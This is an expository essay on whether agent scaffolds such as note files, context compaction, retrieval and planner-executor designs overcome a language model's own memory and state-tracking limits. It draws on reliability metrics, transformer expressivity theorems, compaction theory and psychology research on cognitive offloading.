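# Does External Memory and Scaffolding Free AI Agents from the Limits of the Model Inside?

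## The model, the scaffold and what it would mean to separate them

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in many steps, with a language model choosing what to do at each one. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is more ordinary software, which passes the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and keeps a record of what happened. Engineers call this software the scaffold, or the harness. Much of it exists to make up for what language models do badly alone, especially remembering. Scaffolds keep notes for the model, shorten its history, look up stored facts and split large plans into small jobs.

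If a scaffold does all this well, the model's own weak memory might stop mattering. Or the weakness might come back in another form, since the model still has to write the notes, read them and act on them. Which of these is true matters to anyone who has to judge an agent before trusting it with work, because it determines whether a short test of the bare model (the model answering from its prompt alone) predicts anything about the agent. Such a test is quick and cheap, whereas running an agent through long tasks is slow and expensive.

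*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. It still lists how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model, and how much from the harness, as one of the field's open measurement problems.

### How an agent runs

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In each call, the model receives a text, called the prompt, and returns a reply. The call does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For a later call to build on an earlier one, something outside the model has to save the earlier exchange and send it again. The context window limits how much text a model can take in during one call.

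The scaffold turns this stateless model into an agent by calling it in a loop. It builds a prompt from the instructions, the task and the record so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result, called the observation, to the record. It then calls the model again with the longer record, and repeats this until the model signals that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. So even the simplest agent has an external memory, which is the record the scaffold sends to the model with each call.

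Chen and colleagues distinguish between long contexts, long tasks and long-term memory, which people often treat as the same thing. Context length is a property of the model, the number of steps is a property of the task, and lasting memory is a property of the whole system. An agent can complete a very long task with a small context window if the scaffold keeps shortening the record. Even a model with an enormous window will have no record of today's work tomorrow unless something outside the model stores it.

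### Four tools on one coding task

Suppose an agent has to change a small online shop's program so that it stores every price as a whole number of cents instead of as dollars with a decimal point. Twelve files handle prices. The user mentions in the opening message that one of them passes amounts to an outside payment company and must keep sending dollars. The agent searches for where prices occur, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and goes on to the next file.

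An agent that relies only on the growing record may do well for a while. But suppose it converted the invoice file early on, undid the change when a test failed, and later converted half of the file again. By the ninth file, the model can only determine the invoice file's current state by following those changes in order. Keeping track of a current value through a series of changes is called state tracking. It is hardest when the model has to answer immediately, without written steps (intermediate results that it writes out and can read back).

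Two other limits also affect the model. First, the shop's code has functions for the list price, the sale price and the unit price, each with an old and a new version somewhere in the record, and the model may use the wrong one. Psychologists call this confusion among similar items interference. Second, the user's remark about the payment company is now followed by thousands of lines of test output. It still fits in the context window, but models can make worse use of a fact when the text around it is long.

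A note-taking file would help with the invoices. After each edit, the agent writes a line in the file, such as "invoices: half converted, totals still in dollars", and it reads the file before the next edit. The model then doesn't have to work out the current state from a long series of past events. But it must write the line correctly and update it when the state changes, because trusting an outdated note can be worse than having none.

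Context summarization, also known as compaction, keeps a long record within the context window. When the record nears the window's limit, the scaffold has the model write a short version and continues from that, so the next call starts from perhaps a page of text instead of thousands of lines. The model still has to choose what to keep. If the summary leaves out the payment company, no later call will include it unless the user's message is preserved somewhere else.

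Retrieval memory is a store outside the context window from which the scaffold fetches selected items. Suppose someone told the agent last month how the shop rounds refunds. The agent searches the store for "refund rounding" and the passage enters the prompt, so the shop's rules don't all have to stay in the prompt all the time. But the model has to start a search when a rule might apply, and use words that will find it. If the shop has since changed the rule, the store may hold both versions, which brings back the interference.

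A planner-executor scaffold divides the work among separate calls of the model. One call, the planner, lists twelve jobs, one for each file. The other calls, the executors, each receive a single file and the rule for converting it. No executor has to track the whole project or read the test output for the other eleven files. But the planner has to divide the task properly and pass the exception to the executor that converts the payment file.

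*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of this style of engineering, gives a similar example, an agent adding a feature to a large codebase. Without outside help, the model must keep the code's structure, the project's conventions and the state of the work active in one fragile prompt. With help, stored project memory supplies the background, while the harness orders the steps, checks the outputs and manages failures. The model may be the same in both cases, but the task reaches it in a different form. Zhou and colleagues also argue that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changes like this rather than from changing the model. That may well be true, but the model may still matter, because two models could both gain a great deal from the same scaffold and differ as much as before.

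### Reliability, repeated attempts and long tasks

An agent is reliable to the extent that it succeeds consistently, over repeated attempts and over longer tasks. The usual benchmark score, pass@1, captures only part of this. It is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged the same way.

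Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half. The second has an independent 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first agent's pass^4 is still 50%, but the second's is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Once people know which tasks the first agent can solve, they can safely give it those, but they can't safely give the second agent any task.

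Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word more broadly and try to keep reliability apart from ability altogether. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide it into four parts:

- consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness: it copes when a tool fails or a user rewords the request
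- predictability: its stated confidence matches its actual success
- safety: its failures do limited harm

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistent outcomes by taking the success rate p on each task over repeated runs, computing (2p − 1)^2, and averaging the results. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, one that it solves half the time scores 0, and one that it solves 80% of the time scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task is therefore perfectly consistent, which is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but the score has to be read alongside a success rate. pass^k combines consistency with success, since only repeated success raises it. When Rabanser and colleagues applied their twelve metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Some memory tools could plausibly show the same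 pattern, raising pass@1 but doing much less for pass^k.

Long tasks are also harder for an agent. Let p be the per-step accuracy, the model's chance of getting a step right when the input for that step is correct. If a task has s steps that must all go right, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the agent completes the task with probability p^s. With p = 0.99 and s = 100, it succeeds about 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it succeeds about 90% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same two agents would succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, a difference that a small benchmark could easily fail to detect.

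Real tasks depart from these assumptions in both directions. An agent that runs tests may notice a bad edit and repair it, so a wrong step doesn't always make the task fail. But steps may also get harder as the record grows, which lowers p and makes the formula overestimate the chance of success. The formula still shows how a scaffold can help. It can raise p by giving the model cleaner input or by having several calls vote on a single step. It can also reduce the number of steps the model has to take, or make errors easier to repair. These changes won't necessarily remove the differences between models, because a difference in p that is too small to notice on short tasks can determine whether a long one succeeds.

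### Three claims about a tool

Showing that a tool makes agents better is different from showing that the model's limits no longer matter, though the two are easy to confuse. There are three related claims to distinguish, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

1. The tool raises reliability.
2. With the tool in place, a bare-model diagnostic no longer predicts reliability. (Such a diagnostic is a short test of one ability, for instance state tracking; the working-memory-inspired probe WMIP is an example.) This is decoupling.
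3. With the tool in place, a different ability of the model begins to predict reliability.

Three imaginary models make the differences plain. Their diagnostic scores happen to equal their success rates without the tool.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Success without the tool (%) | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Success with the tool, if all gain equally (%) | 40 | 70 | 100 |
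| Success with the tool, if it decouples them (%) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Success with the tool, if the order changes (%) | 60 | 90 | 70 |

If all three models gain equally, the tool is a success and the diagnostic is as useful as before, because a model that scores 30 points higher on the test still has a success rate 30 points higher. An engineer who saw only the gains might claim that the tool had overcome the models' weak state tracking. A buyer who believed this and chose model A for its price would get an agent that fails 60% of the time.

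If all three end at 80, the average rises and there is also decoupling. The weakest model gains 60 points, the strongest gains nothing, and the diagnostic scores no longer help in choosing an agent. Testing one model could not establish this, because decoupling concerns how several models compare. However much model A's success rises, model C's could rise just as much or not at all.

If the order changes, model B does best. Suppose that a separate test of how faithfully a model keeps a file up to date gives the three models 55, 85 and 65. That test tracks the aided results perfectly, while the correlation between the old diagnostic and success falls from 1 to about 0.33. In this case the model's limits matter a great deal, but the old test measured the wrong ones.

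Results of 60, 70 and 80 would be harder to classify. The order and the correlation would stay intact, but a thirty-point difference on the diagnostic would now correspond to only a ten-point difference in success. Whether to call that decoupling is partly a matter of taste, so it is sensible to report the size of the differences along with the correlation. A score of 100 for every model would also call for caution, because the tool may have removed the differences or the tasks may have been too short to show them, as with the two agents that performed similarly at ten steps but differed clearly at a hundred.

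### Two ways of seeing an aid

Psychologists and philosophers argued about people and their notebooks long before language-model agents existed, and two of their ideas bear on what a test should measure.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished between a system view and a personal view of an aid such as a shopping list. In the system view, the person and the list together remember more than the person would alone. In the personal view, the list changes the person's task. Instead of recalling the items in the shop, she has to write the list, remember to look at it and read it correctly, and her memory is no better than before. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, Hutchins (1999) likewise argues that someone who writes something down and reads it later is using a different set of skills to do the memory task.

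How much a change to a task helps depends on who or what is doing it. In *The Power of Representation*, Norman describes a game in which two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Most people would find this hard. But if the digits are arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals each sum to 15, the game becomes tic-tac-toe, which people find easy. Norman adds that the arithmetic version is easier for a computer program. If this pattern is general, a form of notes that suits one language model may not suit another equally well.

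An aid can also introduce errors. Norman cites a study in which arthritis patients tried to write down what they took each day, with their medicine bottles in front of them. They made errors about 14% of the time on average, and those with the most doses made errors slightly more than 30% of the time. Pill boxes with a compartment for each time of day should help, but the patient has to load the box, and one patient loaded double the recommended amount. Patients tended to load another box correctly, but took over nine minutes on average each time. The boxes didn't help with the underlying problem of interpreting the prescription. An agent that has misunderstood the state of the invoice file is in much the same position when it writes its notes.

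The two views lead to different tests. On the system view, the way to predict an agent's performance is to test the model together with the scaffold it will use. The personal view suggests identifying the new tasks the scaffold creates, such as recording a change, deciding when to look something up and choosing between an old entry and a new one, and then testing the bare model on those. The personal view therefore gives a reason to expect the third claim to be true fairly often, because if a tool replaces recall with reading and writing, skill at reading and writing should matter more.

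The other idea, which goes further, is that an aid can be part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers argue for it in *The extended mind* (1998). Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. Anyone who objects that the notebook is outside his head is assuming that beliefs must be inside the head, which is the point in dispute.

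Clark and Chalmers do not extend this to every written note. Three features of Otto's case play a crucial role: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. They mention a fourth, that he consciously endorsed the information in the past, but think it arguable. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in their argument, that processing outside the brain can belong to the mind and, more contentiously, that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Dror and Harnad (2008) disagree with the general view in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, holding that a tool can extend what a thinker can do without becoming part of the thinker.

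We can predict performance without settling whether a tool is part of its user's mind, since both sides accept that a person can do more with the tool than without it. But the extended mind thesis gives a reason to think that taking the tool away may make a test invalid. Clark and Chalmers argue that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of a brain would. If an agent always works with its note-taking file, a test without the file measures a system that nobody plans to use.

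Otto's conditions are hard for an agent to meet, however. A scaffold can ensure that the file is available, if necessary by pasting it into every prompt, but it cannot ensure that the model acts on what the file contains. Automatic acceptance helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but it can also lead him to act on the notebook's errors. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore walks to the wrong street.

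Clark and Chalmers also concede that the brain is a proper object of study, because they are sympathetic to the idea of a "Naked Mind", the set of resources that a thinker can carry anywhere. The bare model is worth studying for a similar reason. Developers often change scaffolds and keep the model, so someone comparing models for a scaffold that does not exist yet has little else to test.

But something can be a proper object of study without being a good predictor. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) point out that memory in an airline cockpit involves the pilots, the objects they handle and the information that passes between them, so even a complete theory of individual memory would not be enough to explain how it works. By the same reasoning, perfect knowledge of a model's unaided memory would not be enough to predict how an agent will perform. It might still be a large part of what one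 needs, since even good instruments are little help to pilots who misread them. How large a part will vary with the tool and the length of the task. To find out, one could test several models with and without the scaffold and see whether the scores without it predict the scores with it.

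## What mathematics says external memory can and cannot remove

Computer scientists can work out the most a scaffold could achieve before anyone tests it. They have compared transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with the standard theoretical models of a computer. The results show which of a model's limits external memory could remove in principle. Most of these results assume that every call to the model returns the right output, which real models don't always do.

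### One pass through a transformer

A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, every position in the text collects information from other positions at the same time. A longer input increases the computation in each layer but not the number of layers. This is a problem for calculations in which each step needs the result of the previous one, because the number of steps can grow with the input.

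Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why theorists compare a transformer to a circuit, a set of connected gates that each turn yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, and a majority gate outputs yes if more than half are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates along its longest path. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits built from gates like these can solve when the depth stays fixed as the input grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. AC0 is a smaller class, defined the same way but without majority gates. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0.

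Each class in this table contains the ones above it.

| Class | A typical problem |
|---|---|
| AC0 | Does the map show a road from A to B? |
| TC0 | Are more than half of the roads on the map closed? |
| NC1 | Which of five cups hides the ball after a long series of swaps? |
| L | Is there a route from A to B if all roads are two-way? |
| NL | Is there a route from A to B if some roads are one-way? |
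| P | Does a conclusion follow from a list of facts and if-then rules? |

L and NL contain problems that need only a tiny working memory, enough to store a few positions in the input, and an NL machine may also guess which step to take next. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The last four problems in the table are among the hardest in their classes. Most theorists believe that TC0 circuits can't solve any of them, but nobody has proved it, so these limits on transformers rest on conjectures.

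The cup problem is a pure case of state tracking. For routes, a rough intuition is that one layer can join two known stretches of road into a longer one, so the distance a model can trace might double with each layer. A deep model could then handle any map below a certain size and fail beyond it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier work consistent with this. Leading models did almost perfectly on small graphs, while transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew. If the conjecture is true, the theorem implies that a fixed model must eventually fail as maps grow, but testing is needed to find the size at which it fails.

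### Written steps and unlimited memory

When a model writes out steps, it makes another pass through all its layers for each new piece of text, and each pass can use what earlier passes produced. The cup problem becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, because the next step then needs only that position and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate steps add. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is enough for the cups. If the number of steps grows as the square of the length, the transformer can find routes on one-way roads. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems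 in P.

These results assume that the precision of the model's arithmetic grows slowly with the length of the text. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a model in use has a fixed precision and a fixed context window, so a proof that lets either one grow describes a family of models. They show that the computing power of a single fixed model depends heavily on how the software manages the context. If the system carries information forward only in summaries, its working memory stays constant however long it runs. If it appends its output to a queue and reads the queue through a sliding window, its memory is proportional to the length of the input. A richer external memory can remove the limit.

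*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, could simulate a universal Turing machine with the help of external memory. A universal Turing machine is a very simple theoretical computer that can run any program if it has an unlimited tape to write on. Schuurmans stored the tape in an outside dictionary and wrote a prompt for each of the machine's 15 states. In each cycle, the software inserted the current tape symbol into the prompt, the model replied with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the software stored all three. The machine uses two symbols, and one state ignores them, so there were only 29 cases to check. With randomness turned off, the model got all 29 right, which means that the system could in principle compute anything a computer can.

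*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the need for outside software to manage the memory weakens this result, and that a model can be universal without external memory. But universality requires very little of the model. Schuurmans could not get Flan-U-PaLM to follow if-then-else instructions reliably and had to rewrite them all as if-then instructions. Some other models failed altogether. Cui and colleagues add that if the scaffold can run Python programs, the system is universal regardless of the model inside. So universality doesn't help in choosing between models, since a poor model can have it as easily as a good one.

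### A search made of trivial questions

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a sharper result about scaffolds. Suppose a map shows five towns joined by one-way roads, and the task is to decide whether there is a route from A to E. The scaffold marks A as reached and asks the model whether there is a road from A to each other town. It marks the towns that A leads to, asks the same questions about those, and continues until it finds no new towns. For N towns, this procedure, called breadth-first search, takes at most N² questions and three yes-or-no marks per town, plus a few counters, so five towns need at most 25 questions and 15 marks.

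Each question is a table lookup, which is in AC0. But the full problem, deciding from the map alone whether a route exists, is NL-complete, meaning that it is in NL and every other problem in NL can be translated into it. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NL, and the theorem assumes the conjecture that they can't. Under this assumption, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve the problem for every map, even if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Writing that few steps doesn't help because they allow only a polynomial number of possible texts, and a TC0 circuit could check all of those at once.

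The added power in this theorem comes from the software, much as it does when a scaffold can run Python. Breadth-first search is an ordinary program that could read the map without the model. The limit also applies only to models that write very little. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a transformer that writes enough steps can solve the same problem without a scaffold.

Calling a model many times is not enough, however, because the calls have to build on each other. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes a connectivity task that one long series of written steps can solve but a majority vote over many short ones cannot, again under a standard conjecture.

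Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do without its scaffold. They trained tiny transformers of about 680,000 parameters to produce strings of matching brackets or to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. They then placed these models in scaffolds, one of which scored each proposed move and sometimes undid it. Another used A* search, which keeps a list of positions and explores the most promising first, and considered only the two moves the model rated most likely. Finally, they trained a student model of the same size on written records of the model and scaffold working together.

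The students fell well short of the original model with A* search, which solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Students trained from scratch on the records did worse than the original model did without any scaffold, and students that started from the original model stayed close to that level. Longer training and twenty times as many records barely helped.

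Making the student larger helped. On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking scaffold, but with A* search the gap only shrank, from 65 percentage points to 13. A simpler scaffold, which just deleted the last four brackets after a mistake, was also easier to learn. A same-size student reached 97% on familiar strings, against 99.6% for the scaffold with a perfect checker, but only 68% against 87% on unfamiliar ones. In a third experiment, on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model matched its scaffold once its training included at least 19 of the 20 written steps.

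The pattern was similar with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. A scaffold that made 85 calls and merged several attempts into new solutions got 43.6% right, while the student leveled off near 36%. Adjusting more of the student's parameters made little difference, but a student with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion beat the scaffold.

Some of the scaffolds had an unfair advantage. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, a checker compared each step with the correct one, so access to the correct steps may explain part of the scaffold's lead. But the scaffold for competition mathematics had no checker and still stayed ahead of the same-size student. It seems safe to conclude that testing a model only without a scaffold can seriously underestimate what it can do with one, although that alone is not evidence of decoupling.

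### What a summary must lose

A summary can be enough for a very long task if the task requires remembering little. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove that when a transformer regularly summarizes its written steps, the context it needs depends on the calculation's working space, not its length. They tested this by training small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudoku by search. A six-layer model learned the search with summaries. Without them, a six-layer model did badly on the longest searches, but an eight-layer model did well. With summaries, a larger model solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which took one million to nine million tokens (short pieces of text) each. These summaries could hold the complete state of the search because a Sudoku grid has a fixed size.

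An agent's history grows, and nobody knows in advance which parts will matter. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) study this problem with two games in *Context Compaction Theory*. In both games, a player has to shorten the history to fit a size limit before seeing a question, then answer the question from the shortened version. In the selection game, the player treats the history as a set of separate items and keeps some of them. In the generation game, the player may write any message that fits the limit. Dropping old tool results is a form of selection, and a summary written by a model is a form of generation.

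The generation game is a familiar problem in communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to solve a problem together. Alice knows the history and Bob knows the question. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob answers. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest message that achieves a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest summary that does. The proof simply treats Alice as the summarizer and Bob as the later model call. Decades of results about messages therefore also apply to summaries.

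Suppose the online shop has 16 files and the summary must record which ones the agent has converted. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible histories, and 16 bits are enough to distinguish them all, with one bit per file set to 1 if it has been converted and 0 if not. A summary of at most 15 bits can take only 65,535 different forms, so at least two histories must share the same summary. Those histories differ on at least one file. If asked whether the agent has converted that file, even a better model will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

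Selection takes more memory here. Naming one of 16 files takes four bits, so keeping the names of all the converted files can take 64 bits. Rules about which names to omit don't help in the worst case, because there are exactly as many histories as possible selections. Every selection therefore has to represent some history, including the selection that keeps all 16 names.

A real agent can easily store sixteen bits, but other questions require far more memory. Suppose an agent has recorded which outside packages a program uses, and the user may later ask whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security flaws. Tirmazi and colleagues show that a summary that always lets the agent answer correctly needs roughly as much space as the full list of packages the program uses.

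They also measured how close a commercial tool comes to the limit. They gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that it would later be asked only whether given addresses were on the list. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. Working from these summaries, the model answered 51%, 54% and 56% of the questions wrongly in three runs, no better than guessing. With the whole list in its context, it was wrong only 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that stores a set compactly but gives some false alarms, would be wrong about a third of the time at the same size. By their formula, the best possible method would be wrong about 26% of the time. So roughly half of the errors were unavoidable in a summary that short, and the rest came from how the model used the space.

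The limit applies only if the agent has nothing but the summary. An agent that can still search the original list can answer correctly, but it has to know when to search. Searching also takes work, which a result called the Library Theorem addresses.

### When calls can fail

A proof that a transformer can do something shows only that suitable weights exist. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that training may not find them. Even a well-trained model makes occasional mistakes, and the more times a scaffold calls the model, the more likely it is that at least one call goes wrong.

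Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with written steps, but that an agent built from such transformers and a memory can. They also tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. As an agent, the model chose the next operation in one call and calculated it in another, and the software wrote the result back into the expression. At 30 operations, the agents scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than the same models answering in one response. On short expressions, an agent sometimes did no better than the single response, or did worse.

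An expression with 30 operations takes 60 calls. By the p^s formula, an agent that gets each call right 99% of the time would solve about 55% of such expressions, though voting across several calls at each step could raise that figure.

The kinds of errors also changed. For GLM4.5-air, one of the models, using the agent reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. Qiao and colleagues attribute this rise to limits in the experimental setup and to the model's failure to follow instructions strictly. Testing the model's arithmetic without the agent would have given little warning of these failures.

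## Do memory tests predict performance when aids are allowed?

The proofs in the last section show what a scaffold could achieve if every call to the model went well. To find out how well fallible users do with notes in practice, researchers can test many individuals' memory, give them an aid, and see whether the memory scores still predict who does best. Psychologists have run such experiments on people for about a decade. They call the use of notes and reminders cognitive offloading, which Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined in a 2016 review as physical action that reduces what a task demands of the mind.

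Much of this research relates offloading to working memory capacity, roughly the number of items a person can keep readily available at once. In operation span, a common test of this capacity, people solve small sums and have to remember letters shown between them.

As with the three imaginary models, if an aid helps everyone equally, a memory test predicts performance as well as it did before. The gap between people with large and small memory capacities closes only if those with small capacities gain more, so an experiment that shows only who gained most can still provide evidence about decoupling.

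### People with reminders and notes

In one widely used task, participants drag numbered circles off a screen in order, most of them across the bottom edge. A few circles have to leave by another edge, and a color cue briefly shows which edge. Participants can try to remember the edge, or they can immediately move the circle close to it, so that its position reminds them when its turn comes. The task tests what psychologists call prospective memory, which is memory for something one has to do later. The coding example makes a similar demand, since the agent has to act on the user's remark about the payment company many files later.

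*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2015) found that reminders made people more accurate on the circle task. People set more reminders when they had more to remember or were interrupted, and older people set more than younger people. A second experiment also gave participants something to remember to do in their daily lives during the following week. The best predictors of whether they did it were their scores on the circle task with reminders and on a matched version without them, though both links were weak. An unaided test can therefore weakly predict how people do in everyday life, where they are presumably free to use a diary.

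The clearest case of aids weakening the link between memory tests and performance is in *Individual differences in working memory capacity predict benefits to memory from intention offloading* (Ball, Peper and colleagues, 2022). People with lower capacity chose to set reminders more often and benefited more from them, and offloading could eliminate the differences in performance that came from poor working memory. A capacity test would then no longer help predict who remembers to act.

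Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, found a less clear-cut result. They gave 65 students the circle task on two consecutive days and separately tested how long a sequence of locations each could reproduce. Although all the students could set reminders, those who could reproduce longer sequences were more accurate on the circle task, with correlations of 0.27 on the first day and 0.37 on the second. Neither measure was perfectly repeatable from one day to the next, and the standard correction for this would raise the correlations to about 0.36 and 0.50.

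But these students set reminders for only about a third of the special circles, partly because the task sometimes gave them extra points for relying on memory. Some of the correlation may come from the circles they tried to remember. In another task, the students copied a pattern of colored squares and could reopen the original as often as they liked. Those with higher capacity reopened it less often and finished faster (the correlations between capacity and time were −0.34 and −0.38). So capacity still mattered when people could offload, but Meyerhoff and colleagues had no condition without aids, so we can't tell from their results whether aids made it matter less.

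Experiments on retrospective memory, the recall of something already learned, have tested people with and without aids. In *Offloading items from memory*, Morrison and Richmond (2020) read lists of two to ten letters to 114 students at about one letter per second. The students then had to repeat each list in order, and any error made the whole answer wrong. They relied on memory alone for one block of 30 lists and could choose to use pen and paper for another.

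Notes helped students a lot with lists of six or more letters. They made no clear difference with four letters, and the minority who took notes on two letters did slightly worse than those who relied on memory. Morrison and Richmond had expected students with lower memory capacity to take more notes and benefit more from them, but found neither. The correlation between unaided performance and how often a student took notes was −0.01. On the longer lists, students who took notes more often gained more, but their memory capacity did not predict the gain.

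Morrison and Richmond call their finding encouraging because it means that notes can help people whatever their memory is like. It also implies that a memory test should predict performance about as well with notes as without them, although this is an inference from the gains. The sample had a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so the study could have missed a weaker tendency for low-capacity students to gain more.

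So the link with capacity seems to have disappeared in one experiment, persisted to an unknown degree in another, and stayed much the same in a third. Richmond, Burnett and colleagues also describe the earlier results as conflicting in *Individual differences in prospective and retrospective memory offloading*. The results may differ because some aids take more skill to use than others. Participants can move a circle with one drag, to a place where they will see it at the right moment. They can more easily make mistakes when writing down ten letters at one per second while listening for the next.

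Errors with notes were common enough to study. In Risko and Dunn's earlier version of the letter experiment, about two thirds of the errors on lists with notes came from wrong or incomplete copying, and one third came from misreporting correct notes. When the notes were wrong, participants reported what they had written about half the time. Morrison and Richmond suggest, but did not test, that conscientiousness or attention to detail might predict the benefit of notes better than memory does, especially with material more complicated than single letters. That would be an example of the third claim, that a tool makes a different ability matter.

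People also have to decide whether to use an aid. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments in predicting cognitive offloading* explains why low memory capacity should encourage people to use one. The less capacity they have, the greater the burden of using some of it, and the more a note can help. But what people believe about their memories seems to matter more consistently than how good their memories are. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, told one group how to set reminders and left another to discover it. In both groups, people with less confidence in their memories set more reminders. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, likewise cite research in which confidence predicted offloading regardless of objective ability.

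People who overrate their poor memory may not take notes and may do badly as a result, even if notes would have let them do as well as people with better memories. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review, notes that many experiments have supplied reminders, but very few have let people choose whether to set them. The same distinction applies to agents. A scaffold that pastes the notes into every prompt supplies the reminder, while one that offers a search tool lets the model choose whether to look them up.

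### Eighteen models with little room to write

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea of a working memory test to language models. They gave 18 models short lists of changes to a score. In one item, Leo and Carol start with 15 points each and James with 18. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then 3 more. The model has to say how many points Leo has at the end, and the correct answer is 12. It must reply with exactly one number in at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room to write out steps.

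The 60 core items have three, five or seven updates. The models got 31.7% of them right, compared with 84.9% on separate questions that required only one update. Accuracy fell as the number of updates grew, from 44.4% with three to 0.8% with a hundred. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than two out of 20 items right.

The whole list stays in the prompt during this test, so the models don't have to remember anything in the ordinary sense. The theorems about circuits don't explain the failures either. Leo's final score is his starting score plus all his gains and losses, added in any order, and TC0 circuits can add up a list of numbers. A transformer could therefore do this task in one pass in principle, unlike the puzzle with the cups and the ball, but most of these models could not do it reliably.

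The p^s formula doesn't explain them either. Command A, one of the 18 models, answered all 90 single-step questions correctly. If its errors came only from individual steps, it should have been nearly perfect on the core items, but it got 31 of 60 right. The formula assumes that each step starts from correct input, and a model that writes nothing down has no reliable intermediate result to start from.

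Hou and colleagues then asked the models to think step by step on the same 60 items, with up to 512 tokens, and scored the last number in the answer. Accuracy rose to 88.0%, and every model improved. Command A got all 60 right, as the formula predicts for a model that never gets a step wrong. With the original instructions and the same scoring, the larger token limit raised accuracy only to about 51%, so it was not the main reason for the improvement.

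A short output limit can easily make such a test misleading. On the 60 core items, which required following three changes to a score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14. The 16-token limit had cut off all of Sonnet's answers and 45 of Opus's. With the larger limit, both models got all 60 right, even when the prompt still asked for only the final number. Under the original limit, a firmer instruction to give only a number raised Opus's score to 52, but Sonnet's only to 11.

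Smaller changes affected the results too. On another set of 30 items, Sonnet scored 0 with the original wording and 27 with more casual wording. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied by 40 percentage points between sets of items generated by the same program. A diagnostic whose scores vary this much will correlate imperfectly with any other measure, even if the ability it tests is important.

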